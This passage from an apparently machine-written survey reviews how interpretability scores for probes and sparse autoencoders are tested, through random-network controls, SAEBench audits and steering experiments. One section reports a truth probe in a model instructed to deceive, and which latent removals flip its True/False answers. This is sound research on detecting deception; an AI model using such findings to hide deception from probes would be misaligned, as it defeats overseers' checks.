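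Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word an arbitrary label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label belongs to each word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the arbitrary ones. If a probe reached 95% on real parts of speech and 90% on arbitrary labels, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and the 95% would be weak evidence that the layer encodes parts of speech.

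A score can pass a shuffled-label control but fail a random-weight control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a simple probe detected sentiment in a BERT model with random weights, although its accuracy would presumably have fallen to chance if the labels had been shuffled. To interpret a control, the researcher has to know what it replaced and what it left unchanged.

### SAEs trained on random networks

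Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied weight randomisation to SAEs. They trained SAEs at several layers of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, then did the same for four altered versions of each model:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| Re-randomised | Random weights throughout, with each weight matrix keeping its original mean and variance |
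| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | The same, except for the vectors that represent words at the model's input and output |
| Step 0 | The weights the model had before training |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but a fresh random vector each time a word appears |

A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. They report the AUROC, where chance is 0.5. If the score reflects what the model learned, the trained version should score clearly higher than all the others.

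The noise control scored near chance, as it should, but the three random versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. In the largest model, their scores overlapped with the trained model's across the layers. The gap between random and trained versions was wider in the smallest model. In models with up to 410 million parameters, scores also fell with depth in both trained and random networks. Someone who had tested only the trained networks might have concluded that training makes later layers harder to describe.

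A random network can have describable latents because it doesn't completely scramble its input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A random weight matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ hasn't, so an SAE can still recover the same sparse pattern. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and their architecture seems to help as well. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors or random noise through a random two-layer network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs from fewer active latents.

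The latents themselves differed between trained and random networks. Those in random networks tended to respond to one word. For example, a latent at layer 12 of the step-0 model was active on "trainers", which is easy to describe. To measure this tendency, the researchers computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on word (or word piece) $t$. The entropy is zero if the latent responds to a single word and grows as its activation spreads over more words. In trained models, it rose with depth, but in the random versions it was generally lower and didn't rise.

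High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent represents something abstract. The noise control's latents also had high entropy, but their descriptions were inaccurate. Some latents in the largest trained model responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions, which is better evidence that they represent something learned. Averaging the description scores over all latents hides these latents among those that respond to a single word.

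### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network alone and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the directions that the SAE adds together. They trained three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values.
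- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can turn by at most 37 degrees from its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

If the usual scores reflect learned features, a fully trained SAE should do much better than these baselines. The results below are for one SAE architecture, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

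| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces. Causal editing uses RAVEL, a test that transfers latent values from one word to another. For instance, an edit might change the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its output for the language Parisians speak remains French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

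Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 on probing (0.72 for trained SAEs), 0.73 on causal editing (0.72), and 0.87 on automatic descriptions (0.90). But no baseline matched the trained SAE on every score. The 0.69 on probing came from the frozen decoder, which was far behind on editing, and the 0.73 on editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which was 0.06 behind on probing.

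Across two architectures and three layers, trained SAEs were also significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so some of the differences that weren't significant may also be real. The scores therefore contain information about training, but a high value on one of them is poor evidence of learned features.

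The baselines can also learn more than the word "random" suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate the chance that any of the 73,728 soft-frozen directions can reach an arbitrary direction in the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space:

$$P \le m\,e^{-n\tau^2/2} = 73{,}728 \times e^{-2304 \times 0.8^2/2} < 10^{-315}$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents, $n$ is the dimension and $\tau = 0.8$ is the cosine of 37 degrees. So if real features have arbitrary directions, the decoder almost certainly can't learn them. But probing and description scores depend on when latents are active. The encoder determines this, and it was still trained. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of latents had description scores above 0.7.

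Another problem with causal editing is that, by definition, an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51. In Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The baselines had little room to score far below the trained SAEs at these layers, so their closeness to the trained SAEs is more informative at layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE scored 0.72.

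### Randomising the explanation

A researcher can also leave the network and the method alone and spoil the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, did this for explanations of an image classifier's last layer. Such an explanation gives each class a set of concept vectors, along with a number for the importance of each concept. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses only these parts to predict the output for class $i$:

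$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,P_k(h)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $P_k(h)$ is how strongly concept $k$ is present and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. SURF then compares the predictions with the real outputs for all classes.

The last layer itself computes a weighted sum, so its own weights provide a perfect explanation. Kumar and Ahuja replaced the importances in this explanation with random numbers, then replaced the concept vectors too. A good measure should give increasingly bad results. They compared SURF with two older measures, ICE-Eval and C-SHAP-Eval:

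| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF, average error | 0 | 2.70 | 3.17 |
| ICE-Eval, average error | 0 | 0 | 3.17 |
| C-SHAP-Eval, agreement with the model's top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |

ICE-Eval never uses the importances, so it can't detect that they are wrong, though this doesn't matter to someone judging only the concept vectors. C-SHAP-Eval did worse, rating the random explanation far above the perfect one. It trains a small network, with about a million parameters, to connect the concepts to the output. That network can presumably learn to predict the class even from random directions, as a probe might, so its success doesn't have to depend on the quality of the explanation.

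SURF had an advantage in this test because its formula has the same form as the layer it explains, which guarantees zero error for the perfect explanation. SURF also applies only to the last layer, so the researcher can't use it to compare layers 3 and 9.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two checks for scores that rate explanations of single neurons. One randomly removes many of the correct concept labels, and the other adds random false ones. The score should fall both times, but many common scores hardly changed.

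Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 10,000 photographs, 100 of the photographs have the label "striped", and 80 are in both groups. Precision, $P$, is the share of the neuron's photographs that have the label, and recall, $R$, is the share of labelled photographs on which the neuron is active. The F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
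| Half the "striped" labels removed | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 100 random "striped" labels added | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

F1 falls after both the removal and the addition, whereas recall does not detect the removal and precision does not detect the addition. F1 is therefore a better single measure than either of them for judging whether "striped" describes the neuron.

### Six SAE scores under audit

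Chanin combined several kinds of test in his audit of SAEBench. He requires that a score:

- rise with an SAE's true quality, where that is known;
- improve as the SAE trains;
- stay nearly the same when the evaluation runs again with a new random seed;
- differ between SAEs by much more than it fluctuates during training;
- rank SAEs the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

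He examined six evaluations. Sparse probing trains probes on a few latents at a time, using five datasets. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes each probe by cross-validation. The other four are automatic descriptions, RAVEL and two tests that switch latents off.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example data in which all doctors are men. The researcher switches off the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias returns:

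$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several professions. It switches off the $N$ latents that most affect one probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the others. A high score on either test is supposed to mean that the SAE isolates a concept in a few latents.

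**Reseed noise.** Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE from Gemma-2-2B. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference is significant at the 5% level:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores contain noise, and $t_{0.025,\,4} \approx 2.78$ allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs.

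| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the minimum reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. It is much smaller relative to the score for descriptions, because that score averages 1,000 latents, though scores for single latents can still be unstable. More runs reduce the minimum reliable difference, but by less than the audit reports. The audit gives about $1.6\,s$ with three runs per SAE and about $1.0\,s$ with five, but its own formula gives $2.3\,s$ and $1.5\,s$.

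**Damaged SAEs.** He also damaged an SAE in two ways. In one version, he shuffled the decoder, which gives each latent another latent's direction but leaves its activity unchanged. In the other, all the weights are random, and about as many latents are active as in the original. He used fewer tests here, so the values aren't comparable with those above.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
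|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three scores don't use the decoder, so a useless one doesn't lower them. This makes it less surprising that SAEs with frozen decoders did well on two of these kinds of test. The other scores fell in both cases, although TPP fell by only about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the original SAE's score.

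A judge in SAEBench can also score about 0.71 by marking every passage as inactive, without reading any descriptions. The random SAE may therefore have scored 0.694 without any successful descriptions. The original SAE's 0.790 is much closer to 0.71 than to a perfect score.

SCR and TPP looked like two of the better scores when tested on damaged SAEs. But Chanin also trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens (words or word pieces) each and scored them during training. TPP improved in all four when $N$ was 10 or less and got worse in all four when $N$ was 50 or more. SCR fell in two of the four even at its standard setting of $N = 10$, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

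A likely reason is that training concentrates a concept in fewer latents, though the audit doesn't test this. Suppose an SAE comes to represent "nurse" with 5 latents. Switching off 50 would then remove 45 others, including some that the probes for other professions use, so TPP would fall because the SAE had improved. This would explain why the direction of the trend depends on $N$. If so, no single $N$ would be fair to all SAEs. The explanation is weaker for the fall in SCR at $N = 10$, since SCR also fell in those two SAEs at $N = 2$.

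**Artificial data.** To find out whether the scores follow true quality, Chanin used activations built from 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and compared their directions with the true ones:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|\cos\left(w_j, d_{\pi(j)}\right)\right|$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $m$ is the number of latents, and $\pi$ pairs each latent with a different true direction $d$ so that the total is as large as possible. A perfect SAE scores 1. These are the rank correlations between the MCC and each evaluation:

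| Evaluation | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features outside the SAE | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The last row is a negative control. It uses rarer features that an SAE of this size isn't expected to represent, so the correlations should be near zero. Instead, TPP correlated more strongly with SAE quality there than on the features it was supposed to test. SCR was related to quality at its standard setting, but it placed a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At $N = 500$, better SAEs tended to score lower.

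Sparse probing did best, although its correlation fell to 0.49 with 16 latents. At that setting, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 while the MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so accuracy could do little to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones.

**SAEs that differ only slightly.** On real activations, sae-probes was the most reliable of the six evaluations, probably because it averages over so many datasets. It easily separated SAEs with different architectures. Chanin then compared four variants of one architecture that differed in a single setting, training each with three seeds. For sae-probes with one latent, the variance had these sources:

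- 27% came from the variant;
- 8% came from the training seed;
- 65% came from changes between snapshots of the same training run, some of which were real improvement.

So the variant matters, but a single snapshot doesn't reliably show which one is best. The result also depended on how many latents the probes used, which should not matter. When probes used two latents instead of one, the rankings from different seeds were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. With 16 latents, each seed ranked a different variant first.

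According to the audit, RAVEL also detects a difference between the variants. The variant accounted for 25% of its variance and the seed for 26%. Averaging three seeds reduces the seed's contribution to about 9%, so the differences between variants are 2.9 times as large as seeds alone would produce. A standard test for four variants with three seeds each would require a ratio of about 4.1. The evidence for sae-probes with one latent is much stronger, because its ratio is about 10.

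The evaluations also agreed less when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.44 for the SAEs with different architectures and 0.08 for the four variants. Researchers usually improve SAEs through small changes like those between the variants, so they could easily keep the wrong SAE if they relied on a single evaluation.

### When a random network scores well

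One objection to these controls is that a random network keeps real structure from its inputs. The latent for "trainers" responds to that word, so a high description score for it is correct. Heap and colleagues accept this, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. They note that earlier work on one-layer transformers found a clear difference in description scores between trained and random networks.

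A score can be informative even when a control scores high, as long as the gap between the real case and the control is large compared with the noise. On sae-probes, a random SAE scored 0.745. The trained SAE scored 0.136 higher, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.003, so the score separates the two very well. In the largest Pythia model, by contrast, description scores for trained and random networks overlapped, so a high average there doesn't support a claim about what the network learned.

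A score can also pass one comparison and fail another. Scores for automatic descriptions distinguished a trained SAE from a random one, but not a trained network from a random one. A researcher could use them to check that an SAE has learned to describe its inputs, but she would need other evidence that the network had learned the features. Her choice of control should depend on which part of her explanation would be false if the control scored just as well.

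### When artificial data are too simple

It is harder to know how far results on artificial data apply to real networks. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features and trained SAEs of four architectures on them. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three architectures recovered almost none. This advantage didn't carry over to real activations from Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive with the trained version as frozen versions of the other architectures were with theirs.

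The conclusions can also change with the details of the data. When the researchers made some features much more common than others, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Explained variance can be high even when most rare features are missed, because common features dominate it. In this setup, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of feature activity.

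Despite that result, explained variance may help to choose between SAEs, even when it is a poor guide to how many features they have found. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on the more structured data that Chanin used, with 20 active latents, explained variance put the four architectures in the same order as feature recovery. The absolute values were still misleading, since an SAE that explained 80% of the variance had an average similarity of only 0.32 to the true features.

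Chanin also varied his artificial data, and the correlation between SCR at its standard setting and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. He considers this range too large for noise to explain, but each new correlation came from only five trained SAEs. A rank correlation across five unrelated pairs of values has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the range is weaker evidence of instability than it looks.

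A failure on artificial data is most convincing when real data show the same fault. TPP and SCR failed on artificial data, and their scores also got worse as SAEs trained on a real language model. Sparse probing's success is less certain because, although its score also improved during training on the real model, nobody knows that model's true features, so the improvement can't confirm that the score tracks them. Automatic descriptions and RAVEL haven't been tested on artificial data because they need real text or a real language model.

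## Whether a score predicts what happens when activations are changed

Suppose the researcher's "striped" probe has passed every test so far, and she knows that layer 6 holds information about stripes. But she wants to explain the network's behaviour by claiming that it uses stripes to recognise zebras. To support this claim, she has to change the activations and see whether the "zebra" output changes. If she wants to rely on her scores for this kind of claim, changing the activations should also have a larger effect for the layers and concepts that scored higher.

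### Information that a network holds but does not use

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example. A layer's activation consists of two numbers that are equal on every ordinary input, $a = (x, x)$, and the rest of the network outputs the second one. A probe that uses only the first number predicts the output perfectly, and its slope implies that adding 1 to that number will raise the output by 1. But the output stays the same, because the rest of the network doesn't use the first number. Ordinary inputs can't reveal this, since the two numbers never differ on them.

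A test of whether scores predict effects has four steps:

1. Score every concept at every layer with one set of photographs.
2. Use a second set to choose the vectors and the strength of the intervention.
3. Change the activations for a third set, which neither of the first two steps used, and record how much the output changes.
4. Check whether the scores predict these effects better than the layer number alone does.

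The fourth step guards against a problem that Hase and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They studied causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a language model. It scrambles the words that name the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores the original activation at one layer at a time and records how far the correct answer recovers. The tracing results were almost useless for predicting where editing the weights would successfully change the model's answer, although the layer with the greatest recovery should be the best one to edit if the fact is stored there. The choice of layer alone predicted success well. Causal tracing is itself an intervention, so even a causal measurement may not predict the effect of a different intervention.

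### Removing what a truth probe reads

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model judged factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. At layer 20, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

To find out which parts of the probe's direction $w$ affect the model's answer, they ranked an SAE's 16,384 latents in two ways. One ranking used the alignment $|w \cdot d_i|$ between the probe and each latent's direction $d_i$. The other used the gradient, which is how sharply the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in the latent. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

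They then removed 16 latents at a time by subtracting each one's contribution from the activation:

| Latents removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned selection that reproduces the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Steepest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

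Removing the best-aligned latents shifted the probe's reading three times as far as removing the latents that were high on both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation's length (13.9% against 5.7%), so a smaller change to the activation can't explain the weaker effect on answers. On statements that weren't used to make the rankings, removing the latents high on both rankings still flipped more answers, although the gap was smaller. It flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for removing an equal number of other latents aligned with the probe.

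Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use information along it. The most effective set of 16 latents also came from the probe, through a selection that took account of how active each latent was. Picking latents by alignment alone failed. The removals didn't make the model honest either. In one test with the latents high on both rankings, 86 of 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results come from one layer of one model, so they don't show how often probes fail to predict behaviour elsewhere.

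### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

A probe can also point in a poor direction for steering even when the network uses the concept. Suppose the first number in a layer is $s + b$ and the second is $b$, where $s$ measures stripes and $b$ measures brightness. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves $s$, so its direction is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. If striped and plain photographs are equally bright on average, the difference between their average activations points along $(1, 0)$. This direction makes a worse probe because brightness affects its reading. But if the later layers use only the first number, moving the activations a distance of 1 along this direction raises that number by 1, while moving them the same distance along the probe's direction raises it by only 0.71.

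The order would reverse if the later layers subtracted the two numbers themselves, so the better steering direction has to be found by experiment. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this for a whole range of directions between the two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations with and without the concept, $\Sigma$ describes the spread within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction gives little weight to noisy dimensions, as a good probe should. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the difference between the averages.

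They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare directions fairly, they set the strength of each push so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times as large, which brings the direction closer to the difference of averages. In a sweep over ten depths, the best $\lambda$ for steering was at least as large as the best $\lambda$ for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, though this criterion is lenient because it counts ties.

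Steering with the most accurate probe achieved 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of averages for truthfulness, and 99% to 111% for sentiment. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than the difference of averages, but this advantage disappeared in two of the models, and shrank in the third, when probing and steering used the same kind of text. So researchers shouldn't choose a steering vector by its accuracy as a probe, or conclude that a network ignores a concept because the most accurate probe for it steers badly.

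### Predicting an effect from ordinary inputs

Guo and colleagues prove a more general limit on scores that use only the activations and outputs from ordinary inputs. Let $F(a)$ be the output, and let $\zeta$ be a vector perpendicular to every difference between the observed activations. Now imagine a second network whose output is

$$F_\zeta(a) = F(a) + \zeta \cdot (a - a_1)$$

where $a_1$ is one of the observed activations. On every observed input, the added term is zero, so the two networks give identical outputs and any such score is the same for both. But if the researcher adds a vector $u$ to the activation, the effects in the two networks differ by $u \cdot \zeta$. Unless $u$ lies entirely within the directions in which the observed activations vary, this difference can have any size and either sign.

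Gradients supply the missing information because they depend on the rest of the network. If an intervention changes the activation by $\Delta(a)$, its approximate average effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(a) \cdot \nabla F(a)\right]$$

When a latent is removed, $\Delta(a)$ is minus the latent's activation times its direction. The prediction therefore depends on how active the latent is as well as on the gradient. This may explain why the latents with the steepest gradients had so little effect in the truth experiment, since removing a latent that is rarely active changes little.

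Guo and colleagues compared the change predicted by the gradient with the change implied by a linear probe in four language models, using tasks such as naming a country's capital. For steering, the median effect predicted by the gradient was 3% to 5% as large as the probe implied. When they removed single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

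The probe's result is worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In three of the models, the probe predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected latents, while the gradient predicted a noticeable one. Most of these latents were never active at the last word of the prompt, the only position the probe read. A probe that read every position would have avoided some of these errors, although probes that averaged over positions still overstated the effects overall.

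A derivative measures the effect of very small changes, so the gradient should closely match the effect of very small pushes. Its predictions for larger pushes are better evidence. When a push was as large as the latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still gave the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted amount. The researcher can use probe scores to find candidates and gradients to choose among them, but she still has to test pushes of the strength she cares about.

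### Clear descriptions and useful latents

People often choose SAE latents for steering by how well the latents can be described, so it matters whether autointerpretability scores predict steering performance. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE architectures and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's average description score with its steering score. The steering score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, which a language model gave to steered answers for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently.

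Kendall's tau between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If there were no ties, this would mean that the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs. Tau was highest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 latents active at a time. It was −0.22 among those with about 520 active, but each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could easily be chance. The comparison used averages for whole SAEs, so it can't show whether a well-described latent steers better than a badly described one in the same SAE.

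Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, which raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. They report that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanished after this selection, with a tau of −0.069. But this tau measures how interpretability relates to each SAE's percentage improvement, not to its steering score after selection. An SAE that already steered well has less room to improve in percentage terms, so interpretability could still predict which SAEs steer best after selection.

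Another predictor can be computed from the SAE's weights alone. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how closely each latent's direction resembled its 50 nearest neighbours, then found the smallest push along that direction that made a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, latents with closer neighbours needed smaller pushes (a rank correlation of −0.55). The researchers suggest that pushing along one of these directions also affects neighbouring latents, which may promote refusal too. If so, a latent that is easy to steer with may be a poor explanation of refusal, because several other latents contribute to the effect.

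The correlation was weaker at layer 36 (−0.33), where 46 of 100 latents never reached the threshold. Khan and colleagues used the same range of strengths at both layers, so growth in activation norms between the layers may explain some of these failures.

### When score and effect both change with depth

A score can seem to predict effects merely because both rise through the network. In this invented example, the effect is the change in the relevant output after steering:

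| Layer | Score, striped | Effect, striped | Score, wheeled | Effect, wheeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.38 |

Score and effect correlate at 0.94 across all six layer-concept pairs, but at every layer, the concept with the higher score has the smaller effect. The score is therefore useful for predicting which layers will show larger effects, but not which concept will respond more within a layer.

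In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) scored all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B by the accuracy of the logit lens, or how often it reads the correct next word from an intermediate activation. He did this for five families of prompts, such as sums and sequences of weekdays. He then built a difference-of-averages vector for one answer in each family, added it to prompts with other answers and recorded the rise in that answer's probability. He had also used those other prompts to define the vector, so the test wasn't fully separate.

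Across the 130 pairs of layer and family, the score and the effect of steering had a rank correlation of 0.777. But the score was zero in the first 16 layers for every family and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24, and steering also worked mainly in the late layers. Billa used three tests to check whether depth explained the correlation.

**Partial correlation.** For a score $X$, an effect $Y$ and a layer number $L$, the partial correlation is

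$$r_{XY \cdot L} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XL}\,r_{YL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{XL}^2)(1 - r_{YL}^2)}}$$

Billa subtracted each quantity's best-fit linear trend with depth and then correlated what remained. The correlation was 0.507 for the pooled pairs and was significant in four of the five families individually, so a steady rise with depth can't explain the result.

A sudden rise across layers could leave a partial correlation even after a linear control for layer, because a straight line fits it badly. Suppose that the score and the effect are both 0 up to layer 17 and 1 from layer 18 onwards, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.27. Once the layer is known, the score gives no further information about the effect. But the straight line removes only 64% of the variance that comes from the step, and the two quantities share the rest. Their ordinary correlation is about 0.75 and their partial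 correlation is about 0.51, much like Billa's results.

Billa shuffled the effects among the layers of each family 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as 0.777. This rules out an explanation based only on differences between families, such as arithmetic having both higher scores and larger effects than geography at every layer. It doesn't rule out depth as the explanation. Shuffling the layers also removes the effects' rise with depth, so any two quantities that both rise with depth would pass the test.

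A better permutation would keep the layers in order and swap whole families, comparing the scores for arithmetic with the effects for geography, for example. If the correlation remained after the swap, the scores would contain little beyond the usual pattern with depth. Five families allow only 120 arrangements, so the smallest possible $p$-value would be about 0.008.

Billa also left out every pair with a score of zero. He reports that the correlation among the remaining pairs was still positive, and that layer number alone didn't separate effective layers from ineffective ones. The many early layers where nothing happened therefore can't fully explain the correlation. But he doesn't give the size of the correlation that remained. The remaining pairs also come from a narrow range of late layers, where a linear trend with depth would be hard to detect even if the effects rose and then fell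 similarly in every family.

The researcher can remove a depth pattern of any shape by subtracting each layer's average score and average effect from the values at that layer. In the invented table, this turns the correlation of 0.94 into −1. To find out whether a score helps her choose a layer, she can also compare it with a fixed choice. Billa's results allow this comparison. The values are the rise in the answer's probability when steering at each choice of layer:

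| Family | Best of all layers | Highest logit-lens score | Always layer 24 | Most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Changes to words | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the steering layer by logit-lens score worked almost perfectly, but always steering at layer 24 would have worked equally well for three families and lost 8% and 21% of the best effect for the other two. The score helped, but much less than the correlation of 0.777 suggests. The final layer also had to be excluded; otherwise it would have been chosen for geography, even though steering at that layer had almost no effect.

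The last column supports the distinction between readable and used information, but not as strongly as Billa claims. He reports that trained probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, although steering in the early layers did nothing. But if these probes separated prompts with the chosen answer from the rest, as his description suggests, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time on the sequence prompts, because only 10 of the 433 had the chosen answer. And for arithmetic, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe gave 87% of the best possible effect.

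Billa's evidence about concepts is stronger than his evidence about layers. For each of 24 concepts in the same two-answer format, such as "metal" or "wood", he took the highest score and the largest effect. The correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. A shared trend over layers can't create this correlation, because each concept has only one pair of values. Some of the correlation comes from concepts for which both values were close to zero. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, it was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

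Even so, these experiments measure the probability of particular words. A late-layer vector that points towards the word "wood" at the output step can make that word more probable whether or not the model was using the concept of wood at that layer. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that their late-layer vectors followed answer letters more than the meanings assigned to those letters.

### How much an intervention can establish

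One objection to this whole approach is that interventions are themselves imperfect evidence. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one steering vector as the representation of a concept. Let $J$ be the matrix that turns a small change in the activation into a change in the outputs. If there is a vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$, then

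$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer identically, although they can point in quite different directions. The proof applies to small pushes, and the matrix $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. Exact equivalence therefore requires a direction that the later layers ignore for every prompt, and the argument doesn't establish that real models have one.

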